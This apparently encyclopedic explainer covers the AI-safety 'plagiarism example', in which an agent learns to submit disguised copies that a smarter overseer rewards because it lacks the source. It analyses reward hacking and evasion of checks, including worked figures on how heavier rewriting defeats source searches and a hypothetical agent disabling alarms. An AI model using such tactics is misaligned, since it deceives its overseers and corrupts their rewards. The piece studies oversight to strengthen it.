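# The plagiarism example: why an overseer more capable than an AI agent can still reward it wrongly

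## What is the plagiarism example?

The plagiarism example is a thought experiment in AI safety, the field that studies how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems behave as people intend. A system is rewarded for original creative work and learns to rewrite an obscure existing work instead. The person giving the rewards is more intelligent than the system and would recognise the copy if they saw the two texts side by side, but they don't know which book to compare it with. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, proposed the example in 2016. It illustrates what he called informed oversight, the problem of how to let the judge of an AI system's work know everything the system knows about the quality of that work.

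### Agent, overseer and reward

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 survey of open problems by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the word "agent" for a system that pursues goals by producing a series of actions. An action can be a chess move or a whole novel. An overseer, which can be a person or another AI system, judges the action and gives it a number called the reward. Reinforcement learning makes the agent more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward.

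For some tasks, a program can compute the reward, for example by checking who won a game of Go. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) distinguish these tasks from those where people must supply the signal, such as driving "well", and from those beyond any single person's judgement, such as designing a transit system. Writing novels seems to belong with the tasks that people must judge, since no program can compute how good a novel is and readers judge novels all the time.

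The problem arises when the reward differs from the real quality of the work. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) defines y as the agent's action, U(y) as how good that action really is, and B(y) as the reward the overseer gives it. (The username belongs to Jessica Taylor, first author of the survey.) For an original novel, U(y) depends on originality as well as plot and prose, so a copied masterpiece has a low U(y) however well it reads. Reinforcement learning trains the agent on B(y) alone, so if the overseer overrates some kind of work, training pushes the agent towards it.

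Christiano and colleagues describe the same danger with a cruder reward. User-reported satisfaction might be a fair proxy for long-term benefit to society until an agent starts to maximise it. The agent may then keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. They treat this as an instance of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The plagiarism example challenges the idea that replacing the crude measure with a thoughtful judge who cares about the right things would solve the problem.

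### The copied novel

In Taylor and colleagues' version of the example, a machine learning system is trained on human novels and must write original ones. By many measures, it is much less intelligent than a person. A human reader evaluates what it writes.

Suppose the system's original novels are weak, but one of its many attempts is a lightly disguised copy of an existing novel. Taylor and colleagues mention only "a simple rewriting scheme"; changing the names and swapping words for synonyms might be enough. The disguise makes the copy hard to find by text search, which looks for matching strings of words, but a reader who had both books would easily see that one came from the other. The reader scoring it has only the copy, so she sees a competent novel she has never read before and scores it as such.

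Training then makes copying more common, and some invented numbers show how quickly. Suppose the reader gives the system's own novels 4 out of 10 and the disguised copies 8, and that one attempt in a hundred is a copy at the start. Suppose also that a simple form of reinforcement learning multiplies the weight of each behaviour by e^(0.1 × reward) after each round. The odds of copying rather than writing honestly then grow by a factor of e^0.4, about 1.49, per round. The system copies slightly more than half the time after 12 rounds, and in more than 99 attempts out of 100 after 24.

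If the reader knows the sources and gives every copy a 0, the same rule cuts copying to less than one attempt in ten thousand within the first 12 rounds. The training procedure and the reader's taste and intelligence are the same as before, so the difference comes from her knowledge of the sources.

Nobody tells the system to cheat in this example, whereas in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) somebody instructs an agent to combine a conference's latest papers into a new submission. The example is more like the video-game player that Taylor and colleagues describe earlier in their survey. That player's reward is the game score, so it would switch to exploiting glitches if it found any that scored higher than playing properly. A programmer can blame that failure on the score counter, which doesn't measure fair play. The AI novelist's reward goes wrong even though it comes from an intelligent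 reader who cares about originality.

So limited a system might never discover copying as a strategy, but copying a good novel takes much less skill than writing one, and the corpus is in the training data. In any case, Taylor and colleagues regard a safety method as unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system's inability to come up with a particular strategy.

They conclude, crediting Christiano, that it is not enough for the human to be cleverer than the system, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. Plagiarism is one example, and they think there are many other hard-to-detect ways in which a system's behaviour could differ from what people intended, at least some of them harmful. The stakes of a plagiarised novel are low, but the same problem arises in jobs with higher stakes. For example, if an agent guarding a computer network were rewarded whenever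 the overseer saw no sign of an attack, disabling the alarms would earn it the same reward as stopping the attackers.

### The copied analysis and the copied painting

In Christiano's post, the agent writes criticism. Saunders retells that version in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* to propose a remedy for it. The agent must write an original critical analysis of some topic, using a library as source material, without plagiarising the books in it. The overseer can also consult the library, but it is so large that the overseer reads only a small fraction of it while working out the reward.

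Saunders also states the exercise's modest aim, which is to train an agent, A, that maximises U "to the best of A's ability". A clumsy but honest analysis from a weak agent would therefore count as a success for the training scheme, while a brilliant one copied from a forgotten book would not. Saunders also makes explicit an assumption, which the novel version needs too, that an overseer given both the analysis and the books it came from will see the plagiarism. Without this assumption, the example would only show that a poor judge can miss plagiarism, which is less surprising.

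Christiano has also used a painting as an example. An overseer who wants original art may be unable to evaluate a picture without understanding how the agent arrived at it, and in particular which other artworks inspired it. If the agent looked things up as it worked, say in an external memory, the overseer can check what it looked at. But the agent may instead have absorbed the properties of particular artworks into its weights, the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts. Then there is no record of what it drew on, and the overseer would need new techniques to extract that information. Christiano was unsure whether any general way of doing this exists.

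The versions differ in why the overseer may miss the plagiarism. In the novel version, the copying is disguised, and a text search would catch a plain copy. In the library version, the agent doesn't need to disguise the copying because there are too many books to check, even though the overseer has the same access to them as the agent. In the painting version, the fact that matters may exist only inside the agent's own network.

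The versions also differ in how clear the offence is. A reader who has both novels can tell whether one copies the other. But paintings normally borrow from other paintings, so an overseer with a complete list of the agent's influences would still have to decide how much borrowing is too much. This makes the painting the weakest version for showing that a good judge can fail because it lacks a single fact. However, it may be the closest to how modern neural networks store what they have learned. Taylor and colleagues don't say how their novelist gets the text it copies. If the text comes from the novelist's weights, the reader of the novel has the same problem as the viewer of the painting.

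### Where the question came from

Taylor and colleagues date Christiano's post to 1 April 2016, and in their acknowledgments they name informed oversight as one of two problems he strongly influenced. The idea was probably in circulation a little earlier, since jessicat's page, last edited on 24 March of that year, already lists Christiano on the informed oversight problem as further reading. The survey separates the problem from scalable oversight, which concerns how to supervise AI systems when human feedback is expensive. Informed oversight, on their account, concerns systems that are complex and potentially deceptive, and it can remain a problem when feedback is cheap. Saunders's library doesn't quite fit that division, because an overseer with unlimited time could read all of it.

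*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025; AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) still uses the term "informed oversight" and sets two conditions for it: the overseers know everything that the AI system "knew" when it produced an output, and they always endorse such outputs correctly. The reader of the plagiarised novel fails the first condition. If she had the original, she would easily meet the second.

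The question was pressing in 2016 because Christiano had proposed approval-directed agents, which take whatever action a human overseer would rate most highly after time to consider it. Writing down a complete and correct goal for a capable machine looks close to impossible, but under this plan the overseer only has to recognise a good action. In practice a person rates some of the agent's actions, and the agent learns to predict the ratings and act on the predictions. Taylor and colleagues cite TAMER, Knox and Stone's 2009 framework, as an early example in which the learner pursues short-term human approval. They argue that for highly capable systems on complex tasks, the plan depends on several assumptions, including that a smarter agent with time to deliberate can adequately oversee a simpler one. They doubt this assumption because of the plagiarised novel. jessicat calls this difficulty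 a serious obstacle to approval-directed agents and to other approaches that rely on reinforcement learning.

Iterated amplification, Christiano's scheme for tasks that no single person can judge, uses the same assumption repeatedly. A human expert, H, answers hard questions by choosing useful subquestions, giving them to several copies of the current agent, X, and combining the answers. Christiano and colleagues call this combined system Amplify^H(X) and describe it as "modestly smarter" than X alone. X learns from the combined system, then H works with copies of the improved X, and the cycle repeats. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* describes two possible overseers for this scheme. One has between 15 minutes and a day for each task and can look at as much of the material as time allows. The other sees only perhaps ten words of ordinary English at once, to protect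 against inputs that might corrupt the overseer's judgement. The 2018 experiments used five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. A hand-written program stood in for the human, and X learned to imitate the combined system's answers. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would instead learn a reward function from the combined system and train an agent to maximise it. This is the arrangement in the plagiarism example, except that the reader now has a team of AI assistants. The team is designed to be more capable than the agent it scores, but it would still give a high mark to a disguised copy of a book that none of its members could find.

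## Why would a smarter overseer seem to be enough?

The plagiarised novel led Taylor and colleagues to doubt that a smart overseer can adequately supervise a simpler agent. But there is a good argument that it can, even if it scores some works wrongly. An agent can exploit only the mistakes it can predict. If the overseer is the better judge, the agent shouldn't be able to predict any, because the overseer would have noticed the same problem and corrected the score.

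jessicat turns this into a condition on the reward. If B(y) is an "efficient estimate" of U(y) relative to the agent, then maximising B(y) is the same as maximising U(y) from the agent's point of view. "Efficient" here means that the agent can't predict which way the overseer's errors will go.

### Unpredictable errors

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, calls an estimator efficient relative to you if you can't predict a directional bias in its estimates. Such an estimator can still be wrong. A superintelligent machine may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but you shouldn't expect its estimate to be 10% too high. If you could work out that it was, the machine could follow the same reasoning and correct it. The entry compares this with share prices, which are often wrong, although someone who claims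 to repeatedly predict 10% moves in large companies' shares a month ahead is almost certainly mistaken.

The case for a smarter overseer puts the overseer in the machine's place and the agent in yours. If the agent has a reason to think that a certain kind of novel will score too high, a smarter overseer would already have taken that reason into account. The scores would still contain errors, but the agent would have no way to exploit them.

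Good incentives for the agent don't require efficiency. If an overseer gave every work one point too many, the bias would be perfectly predictable, but the agent would still rank its options in the same order. The agent can choose well as long as the works it expects to score higher are the ones it believes are better.

### The derivation

Suppose the agent can submit one of two works. One is a plain story set in the reader's office. She and the agent both know that the story is original and worth 5 out of 10. The other is an ambitious historical novel, worth 9 if its plot holds together and 3 if it doesn't. The agent thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, so it estimates the novel's value at 6.

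The reader is a better critic than the agent, so once she has read the novel she'll know whether the plot holds and give it a 9 or a 3. The agent can't foresee which, but it expects an average of 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 3 = 6, the same as its own estimate. So it submits the historical novel, which is the better choice as far as it knows.

The general version uses some notation. Let K_A be everything the agent knows when it chooses, and K_B everything the overseer knows when it sets the reward. E[U(y) | K_A] is then the agent's best estimate of the work's true value: the average of U(y) over all the possibilities that K_A leaves open, weighted by their probability. An honest overseer's reward is its own best estimate, so B(y) = E[U(y) | K_B]. If K_B includes everything in K_A, the reward that the agent expects is

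E[B(y) | K_A] = E[ E[U(y) | K_B] | K_A ] = E[U(y) | K_A].

The first step substitutes the definition of B(y). The second is the law of iterated expectations, a standard result in probability theory. It holds because the overseer's extra knowledge divides the possibilities the agent has left open into narrower groups, such as "the plot holds" and "the plot fails". The overseer reports the average for the group that matches reality. The agent doesn't know which group that is, so it averages over all of them and gets its original estimate. Since this is true of every work the agent could submit, the work with the highest expected reward is also the one the agent believes is best.

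The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded, illustrates the law with an example that involves no judgement of quality. The task is to estimate the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. Someone who has calculated nothing should guess 4.5 for each of the twenty digits and 90 for the sum. The digit for 101 is 5, so anyone who works that out should move to 90.5. The digit for 102 is 4, and working that out too brings the estimate back to 90. Someone who knows only the digit for 101 should expect a person who knows both to estimate 90.5, the same as their own current estimate, because the digit for 102 is as likely to raise the figure as to lower it.

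ARC states the rule for the case where the second person knows everything the first person knows, and more. Without that condition, the rule can fail even when the second person knows far more. Suppose an overseer has worked out nineteen of the twenty digits, and an agent has worked out only the remaining one, the digit for 102. The agent knows very little about the sum, which it estimates at 89.5 from one 4 and nineteen guesses of 4.5. But it knows that the overseer will use 4.5 where the right digit is 4, so it can predict that the overseer's total will be exactly half a point too high.

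### The premise that fails

The argument for a smarter overseer has four premises:

- The overseer scores honestly, so B(y) is its best estimate of U(y). The reader of the novel does this.
- The agent and the overseer share a prior, meaning that they would hold the same beliefs if they had the same evidence. Otherwise the agent might think that the reader is too fond of happy endings, and expect a bias.
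- The agent submits the work that it expects to earn the most. Real training only approximates this.
- The overseer knows everything the agent knows about the work.

Real agents and overseers would meet the conditions on honesty, priors and choice only roughly, but the copied novel gets its high score even if they meet them perfectly. The problem is that the overseer doesn't know everything the agent knows. Intelligence isn't part of the derivation and serves only as a reason to believe that the overseer has all the agent's knowledge. It's a poor reason because, as jessicat points out, the agent "may think thoughts" while selecting y that the overseer doesn't have. In the plagiarism example, those thoughts include the choice of which book to copy.

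The comparison with share prices has the same limit, since Arbital's scepticism is about people who use public information. An executive who knows that her company is about to admit to fraud can predict that its shares will fall. She needn't be a better investor than everyone else, because she knows something about the company that they don't. Similarly, an agent that copied a novel can know that it did so when a more capable overseer doesn't.

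Suppose the historical novel is a disguised copy of a forgotten book, so it's worth 0 however good the plot is. The agent knows this but the reader doesn't. She assumes that one ambitious novel in ten is a copy, so she takes a tenth off her scores, giving 8.1 if the plot holds and 2.7 if it fails. The agent still can't judge the plot, so it expects the average, 5.4. The office story would earn only 5, so the agent submits the novel, even though it knows the novel is worthless.

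The reader has calculated correctly, and her scores are right on average. Out of ten such novels, nine are originals worth 6 on average, and she gives them 5.4, which is 0.6 too little. The tenth is a copy worth 0, and she gives it 5.4 too. The nine small errors add up to 5.4 and cancel the large one. But the agent knows whether its novel is a copy, so it can predict the error every time.

Making the reader more suspicious doesn't restore the argument. If she assumed that one ambitious novel in five was a copy, ambitious novels would earn 4.8 on average whether or not they were copies. The agent would submit the office story even when it had an original historical novel it valued at 6. Making her a better critic doesn't help either, because she already judges the plot perfectly.

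One comment on the Arbital entry suggests that being efficient relative to someone means roughly being smarter than them in every way, whereas discussions of advanced AI usually concern systems that are smarter in some ways. For the plagiarism example, even "smarter in every way" is too weak if it refers only to general abilities, because an overseer could beat the agent at every task they were both given and still not know which book the agent had copied.

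### What "better informed" means

In the ordinary sense, the reader is better informed about novels than the agent. Economists and statisticians use a stricter definition, which dates to David Blackwell's work in 1953. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains it in terms of signals, which are observations that carry information, such as the result of a medical test. One signal is more informative than another in Blackwell's sense if it is more useful for every decision problem.

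Blackwell proved that this is equivalent to two other conditions, which *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) sets out. The first is that you could produce the less informative signal by "garbling" the more informative one, which means randomly scrambling it without looking at the facts again. A blurred photocopy is a garbling of the original page. The second is that the more informative signal leads to beliefs that are more spread out around the same average. In the example with the honest novel, the agent's estimate is always 6, while the reader's is 9 or 3, with an average of 6.

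Many pairs of signals have no ranking in this order, which is why *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* calls it a partial order. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) explains that which of two sources you should prefer generally depends on what you want and how likely the various possibilities are, and that you can choose without knowing these things only for certain pairs. The reader and the agent with the copied novel aren't such a pair. It's better to ask the reader whether the plot holds together, but better to ask the agent, if it answers honestly, whether the novel is original, because scrambling knowledge of the plot can't turn it into knowledge of where the novel came from.

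How much the overseer and the agent each know also doesn't determine which is better in Blackwell's sense. Information theorists call one channel "more capable" than another if it carries at least as much information about its input, whatever the probabilities of the inputs. A channel can be more capable in this sense without being better in Blackwell's.

Even an overseer who is better informed in Blackwell's sense might not be enough, because Blackwell's order compares the quality of two sources and ignores whether one person has seen both. Suppose half of all novels are copies, an original is worth 10 and a copy 0, and the agent isn't sure which it has. The agent has a hunch that is right 70% of the time. The reader has a plagiarism check that is right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the agent's. Her check is better for every decision, because reversing a quarter of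 its verdicts at random would make it exactly as reliable as the agent's hunch.

When the agent's hunch is that the novel is a copy, it estimates the novel's value at 3. The reader gives 9 if her check comes out clean and 1 if it doesn't. The agent puts the chance of a clean result at 34%, so it expects a reward of 0.34 × 9 + 0.66 × 1 = 3.72. It would therefore submit this novel rather than one that is certainly original and worth 3.5, even though it believes the original is better. The derivation holds only if the reader knows the agent's hunch as well as having a better check of her own. The agent would then expect an average reward of 3.

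Blackwell's order also doesn't account for thinking, because the theory assumes that people draw every possible conclusion from their evidence. But an overseer lacks the missing digit for 102 only because it hasn't done a sum that anyone could do with a pencil. A library book that the overseer hasn't opened is a bit like this. ARC has tried to extend the law of iterated expectations to reasoners with limited computing power, on the principle that such a reasoner shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. It rejected one way of making this precise after running into obstacles on two mathematical test problems, and it left open what the right version would be.

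### How universality would restore the argument

The direct remedy is to give the overseer the agent's knowledge. jessicat considers letting the overseer see the agent's thought processes along with the action, which would make B(y) an efficient estimate again. But the overseer would have to understand something about how the agent's mind works, and jessicat would prefer a solution that relies on weaker assumptions.

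With his idea of universality, Christiano tries to state what an overseer would have to be like for the problem to disappear. The idea covers conclusions as well as facts. *Towards formalizing universality* describes a question-answering system A that is better informed than any particular simpler computation C. Roughly, this means that we would trust A's beliefs over C's whatever else we learned about them.

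Christiano finds out what A believes by asking it. C might not answer honestly, so he allows any reasonable way of working out what C believes, including inferences from its behaviour. For example, if a program outputs 1 for the number 113327, and would have output 0 if the number weren't prime, then in a sense the program "knows" that 113327 is prime. Similarly, if the agent would have written a different plot had the forgotten book's plot been different, then in a sense the agent knows the novel's source, and a universal overseer would have to know it too.

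Suppose the overseer is universal with respect to the agent, and the agent submits y1 rather than y2. The agent picks whatever earns more, so the overseer must have given y1 the higher score. The overseer scores honestly, so it believes y1 is better. Because the overseer is universal, we trust its beliefs over the agent's even after learning what the agent believes, so we should also expect y1 to be better. If y1 were a copy and the agent knew it, the overseer would know too, and y1 would have scored 0.

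This version of the argument drops the assumption of a shared prior. It replaces the agent's point of view with ours, so its conclusion is about what we should expect. Christiano accepts that this is weaker than knowing the agent won't trick the overseer, but he thinks it should be good enough, because our reason for worrying about AI safety is that we expect something bad to happen.

No fixed overseer can be better informed than every computation, because some computation always has more sophisticated beliefs. Christiano therefore lets the overseer grow with the agent, ideally staying only slightly more powerful. In the practical version, the overseer can also use the agent itself as a hint. He suggests, for example, a debate before a human judge in which the debaters have access to the agent's weights and internal activity throughout its training. This might expose a copy whose source exists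 only in the weights. But Christiano doesn't think any of his practical suggestions is plausibly universal without an additional mechanism.

The definition also depends on who trusts the overseer. A debate that Christiano judges may be universal from his point of view, but he would regard a debate judged by someone else, say Alice, as universal only if he believed she knew everything he knows. A scholar who recognised the forgotten book in the agent's novel couldn't regard an overseer that didn't know the book as universal.

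## What does the agent have that the overseer lacks?

The agent knows one fact that the reader of the copied novel does not, the title of the original book. That title is a pointer to the source, meaning information that identifies the existing work a text came from.

A pointer can be very small. If the reader has a library of 10 million works, a seven-digit catalogue number is enough to identify the source. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and halving the library 23 times leaves roughly one book, so the pointer is log₂(10,000,000), or about 23 bits. A 100,000-word novel stored as plain text takes up several million bits, but the reader can already get those from the library. She lacks only the 23 bits that identify which book to open.

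Christiano attributes the difficulty to the fact that the agent only has to look at one existing picture to make a derivative one, while the overseer has to consider every existing picture to check whether a picture is derivative. If the overseer knew which picture the agent had copied, a single comparison would be enough.

A comment on jessicat's page notes that there is a short proof that a picture contains a hidden message, but none that it doesn't. Similarly, naming the source proves that a novel is a copy, but no single book proves that a novel is original. The reader therefore can't reject every work that comes without proof of originality, since an honest agent couldn't supply that proof either. An agent that copied could settle the question by naming its source, but it would then lose the reward.

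### Checking books at random

Suppose the reader has time for 1,000 side-by-side comparisons each time she judges a novel, and she picks the books at random. The detection probability, p, is the chance that she finds the source of a copied work:

p = 1,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.0001.

The overseer catches one copy in 10,000. If she worked ten times as fast, she would make 10,000 comparisons and catch one copy in 1,000. She would have to work 5,000 times as fast to have an even chance of finding the source. Each book added to the library also gives her one more comparison to make, while the agent still needs to read only one book. If the library grew tenfold, the overseer working ten times as fast would again catch only one copy in 10,000.

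Clues about the source help her far more than speed. Each bit of the pointer halves the number of books she has to consider, which helps as much as doubling her speed, so working ten times as fast is equivalent to only 3.3 bits. If someone tells her that the source is a Dutch novel from the 1930s, and the library has 1,000 of those, she can check them all and p rises to 1. That clue contains about 13 bits and helps her as much as working 10,000 times as fast.

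Wide reading helps a little, because a reader can compare the new novel with books she remembers without opening them. If she remembers 5,000 books well and checks 1,000 others, p rises to 0.0006 for a source the agent picked at random.

An agent can also combine several books, so in Saunders's library version the pointer is a set of books. If the agent takes material from three books, the reader's chance of finding at least one of them rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0003. But the one she finds may account for only a third of the novel, and her chance of finding all three is about one in a trillion.

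### Searching for the source

A sensible overseer would use a search tool to find the most promising books to check. *FindMyText* (Olsen, Lison and colleagues, 2026) searches 50.7 million web documents, five times as many texts as the imaginary library holds. The most thorough way to compare two texts by computer is to line them up word by word or letter by letter, and the work grows with the product of their lengths. Two 100,000-word novels take about ten billion steps even when compared word by word. That is too much work for a large collection, so the tool builds an index in advance.

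To build the index, the program splits each document into overlapping sequences of four words and turns every sequence into a number. It keeps the smallest number from each run of six consecutive numbers as one of the document's fingerprints. The index records which documents contain which fingerprints. To check a new text, the program looks up that text's fingerprints in the index, so it never has to open most of the collection. If two texts share nine words in a row, they always have a fingerprint in common.

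This index would find the source of an undisguised copy almost immediately. But if the agent changes every fourth word, no four-word sequence survives, and the index has almost nothing to match. The tool isn't meant to catch such a copy. It is meant to find near-verbatim text, for example when a publisher wants to know whether a book is in a company's training data. For their tests, Olsen and colleagues had a language model paraphrase passages, shuffled passages, and added stray web text. They stopped when the result shared no more than a sentence or two with its source, and they counted it as a text that the collection does not contain, a standard by which the disguised novel is original.

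A search that looks beyond exact wording is better at finding disguised copying. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Representational Similarity*, use a search with two stages. The first stage, which takes little compute, ranks possible sources by shared words and similarity of meaning, and keeps the best 1,000. The second stage, which takes more, compares only those 1,000 with the suspicious document. A language model measures how predictable the document is on its own, and how predictable it is after the model has read a candidate source. If the document reuses the source, the source should make it easier to predict.

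The second stage compares a document with a possible source, much as a person might read two novels side by side. Guo and colleagues tested it on 300 pairs of copied documents and sources, replacing some or all of the reused material in each source with unrelated news passages. The more of the genuine material they left in, the more predictable the copied passages became, while the predictability of newly written passages barely changed. So even a very good comparison can find nothing if the true source isn't among the candidates.

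Let q be the probability that the search puts the source among the 1,000 books the reader has time to compare. She finds the copy exactly when the source is among them, so her detection probability is q. The agent can lower q by rewriting the copied text.

Rewriting hides the source by lowering its place in a ranking of books by similarity to the copy. If the agent copies a forgotten novel about a lighthouse keeper word for word, the source ranks first. If the agent changes the names, the setting and most of the wording, other lighthouse novels may resemble the copy more closely than the source does. Guo and colleagues point out that independently written documents on the same topic can be very similar, while a heavily rewritten document may be only weakly similar to its source. Once 1,000 independently written books rank above the source, the reader never opens it.

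The search is more likely to miss a source in a larger library. Guo and colleagues tested their search on 86,822 possible sources, and on average the first 100 results included 96% of a document's true sources. The imaginary library, with 10 million books, is about 115 times larger. If 20 innocent documents outranked a source in the smaller collection, and similar documents were equally common in the larger one, about 2,300 would outrank it there, and the source would miss the list of 1,000. So we can't infer q for the imaginary library from the 96%.

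There is some evidence that heavier rewriting makes copying harder to find. In a 2025 competition, almost all systems found less of the machine-written plagiarism when it was made with complex prompts, according to *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (2025). Paraphrasing can also keep a tool from reporting a source it has found. In tests described in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), text-matching tools identified the right source for most machine-paraphrased documents, but the overlap was often too small to trigger a report. An overseer who relied on those reports would miss the copying.

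### When copying pays

Whether the agent gains by copying depends on p and on how good its own work is. On a scale from 0 to 1, suppose the copied novel looks worth 0.9 and is worth 0. The agent's honest novel looks worth 0.6 and is worth 0.6. If the reader finds the source, she gives the copy 0. The expected reward for copying is then

(1 − p) × 0.9,

which is more than 0.6 whenever p is below one third.

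| How the reader looks for the source | p | Expected reward for the copy | Reward for honest work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 random comparisons | 0.0001 | 0.8999 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 random comparisons | 0.001 | 0.8991 | 0.6 |
| Search tool, heavily rewritten copy (q = 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.6 |
| Search tool, break-even point (q = 1/3) | 0.333 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Search tool, plain copy (q = 0.95) | 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.6 |

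The values of q in the table are invented, but the break-even point follows from the payoffs. The overseer needs to find only about one copy in three to make honest work the better choice. Random checking would have to be more than 3,000 times faster to reach that rate. With a search tool she may start well above one third, but the agent can then increase its reward by rewriting the copied text more heavily until q falls below that level.

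The break-even detection rate falls as the agent's own writing improves. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the honest reward to the copy's apparent value. An agent whose own novels are worth 0.3 gains from copying unless the reader catches two copies in three. If its novels are worth 0.8, catching one in nine is enough. This suggests that copying should become less attractive as the agent learns to write. However, Taylor and colleagues warn that more capable systems are also better at finding loopholes, and an agent that writes better can presumably rewrite copied text better. A penalty for caught copies would also lower the break-even rate.

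The reader can't make up for not finding the sources by trusting the agent less, because cutting every score by the same proportion can't reverse their order. Suppose she knows that copying is common and halves every score. The copy now earns 0.45 and the honest novel 0.3. If she takes off 90%, they earn 0.09 and 0.06, so the copy still earns one and a half times as much.

If she were instead suspicious only of excellent work, because this agent rarely produces any, she would mark down originals as much as copies, as with the ambitious historical novels. To make copying unattractive, she would have to give a novel that looks worth 0.9 a score below 0.6. An agent that had learned to write such a novel itself would then earn more by submitting one worth 0.6.

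The agent could also copy something less impressive. If the reader becomes suspicious of work that looks worth 0.7 or more, a copy that looks worth 0.69 still earns more than the 0.6 the agent would get for honest work. She can prevent this by becoming suspicious at 0.6 instead, but then the agent gains nothing by improving, which defeats the purpose of training it.

Discounting excellent-looking novels by the true rate of copying would not eliminate copying. Suppose the reader knows the share s of these novels that are copies, and the agent occasionally writes an excellent original. The average value of the novels is 0.9 × (1 − s), and an honest reader gives each of them that score. While s is below one third, copying earns more than the 0.6 the agent gets for its ordinary work, so training increases copying. Above one third, copying earns less, so training reduces it. The share of copies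 therefore settles at one third, where each excellent-looking novel earns 0.6 and an excellent original earns no more than an ordinary one.

### Why training favours copying and obscure sources

This can happen even if the agent doesn't plan to deceive anyone and doesn't know p, or even that an overseer exists. It only has to copy occasionally, perhaps because it reproduces text from its training data with small changes. The training procedure uses the text and the score, which don't record where the text came from.

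Copying can take over before the reader finds any case of it. In the earlier calculation, copies crowded out the system's own novels within 24 rounds. If the system makes 100 attempts in each round, it submits about 1,200 copies in that time. A reader who finds one copy in 10,000 has an 89% chance of catching none of them. Even if she caught one, a single score of 0 among 1,200 high scores would barely slow the growth of copying.

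So far p has been the same for every book, but readers know some books much better than others. A copy of a famous novel with the names changed will probably fool nobody. Suppose the reader gives a copy 0 if she recognises it and 9 out of 10 if she doesn't. If she recognises famous novels 95% of the time, copies of them score 0.45 on average, while copies of equally good but forgotten novels score almost 9.

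Suppose the system starts by making 999 copies of famous novels for every copy of a forgotten one, because famous books appear more often in its training data. Under the same training rule as before, copies of forgotten novels outnumber copies of famous ones by two to one after nine rounds and by 28 to one after 12. The reader might see a lot of crude copying early in training, then see it disappear, and could easily conclude that the system had learned to write its own novels.

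The agent can earn more by copying a worse book if readers are less likely to recognise it. A copy that looks worth 0.95, from a book that one reader in four would recognise, earns 0.71 on average, while a copy that looks worth 0.8, from a book that nobody remembers, earns 0.8. Training therefore favours good but little-known books, if the agent has access to any. The effect is probably weaker for an agent that copies from memory, because neural networks are more likely to memorise text that appears many times in their training data, and such text tends to be famous.

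The same pressure applies to how the agent disguises copying. If one way of rewriting leaves the source at the top of the search results and another pushes it off the list, copies rewritten the second way pass more checks and get more reward. Training then makes the second way more common, even though the agent has never seen the search tool.

Saunders finds a similar pressure in his own scheme, which tries to deter forbidden actions by punishing the few that the overseer detects. An agent that is unsure whether its work breaks the rules has a reason to prefer actions that would be hard to detect if they did. The scheme can also distort an honest agent's choice of subject. Saunders imagines an agent choosing between analysing Shakespeare and analysing an obscure blog post. It doesn't want to plagiarise, but it hasn't read everything in the library and might accidentally repeat what someone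 else has written. This is more likely with Shakespeare because there are far more books about him, so the agent chooses the blog post, even if an analysis of Shakespeare would be more valuable.

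## How does this differ from an ordinary capability gap?

Overseers often score work wrongly because of a capability gap, meaning that they couldn't judge the work correctly even with all the relevant facts. For example, a beginner who marks a grandmaster's chess game will make mistakes even with a full record of the moves. The reader of the copied novel has an information gap instead, since she could judge the novel correctly if someone told her the title of the original.

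### Three tests for a failed judgement

In an ordinary capability gap, more time or skill would have corrected the judgement, whereas in the plagiarism example one additional fact would have. That fact can't be the verdict, because telling a judge the right score would correct any mistake. The judge must also be able to check the fact with the skill she already has, or she would be trusting whoever supplied it. The title of the copied novel meets both conditions, since she can open that book and compare.

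Suppose a Go program plays a move that strong professionals think is a mistake, and the move wins the game 50 turns later. This is an ordinary capability gap, because the professionals can see the whole board and so have the same facts as the program. Another hour of study probably wouldn't change their minds, but a much stronger player might see the point of the move at once. It's hard to think of a single fact that would convince them. The program could show them the continuation it expects, but they would want to know what happens if the opponent replies differently. A good move has to work against every reply, so a full justification is an enormous tree of variations.

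A proof that is too hard for its reader usually looks similar. Someone who has never studied the field can have every line in front of them and still not know whether the proof is right. More time helps only if they spend it learning the field, in which case they gain skill. But sometimes one fact is enough. Leonhard Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century that it always takes at least five positive fifth powers to add up to another fifth power. If somebody sends you a 200-page proof of this, you may not understand a single page, but you can still reject it because

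27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

Anyone with a calculator can check this. The check doesn't show where the proof goes wrong, but it settles whether the proof can be right. You lacked both the skill and the fact, but learning the fact made up for the missing skill because it gave you another way to reach the answer.

More skill as a critic wouldn't help the reader of the copied novel, because she already judges everything on the page correctly. More time would help very little, as the earlier figures for random checking show, but the title of the source would be enough for her to detect the copying. The agent has the opposite problem with the ambitious historical novel. It has the whole text but can't tell whether the plot holds together.

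### When computing power replaces the fact

With unlimited time, the reader could find the source by comparing the novel with every book in the library. At an hour per comparison, that would take more than 1,100 years without a break, but a fast enough computer could do it in an afternoon. A computer search found the counterexample to Euler's conjecture in 1966. There are about 18 million ways to choose four whole numbers from 1 to 143, allowing repeats, and a modern computer can try them all in seconds. Even the Go professionals' problem would disappear if they had a computer that could play out every possible continuation.

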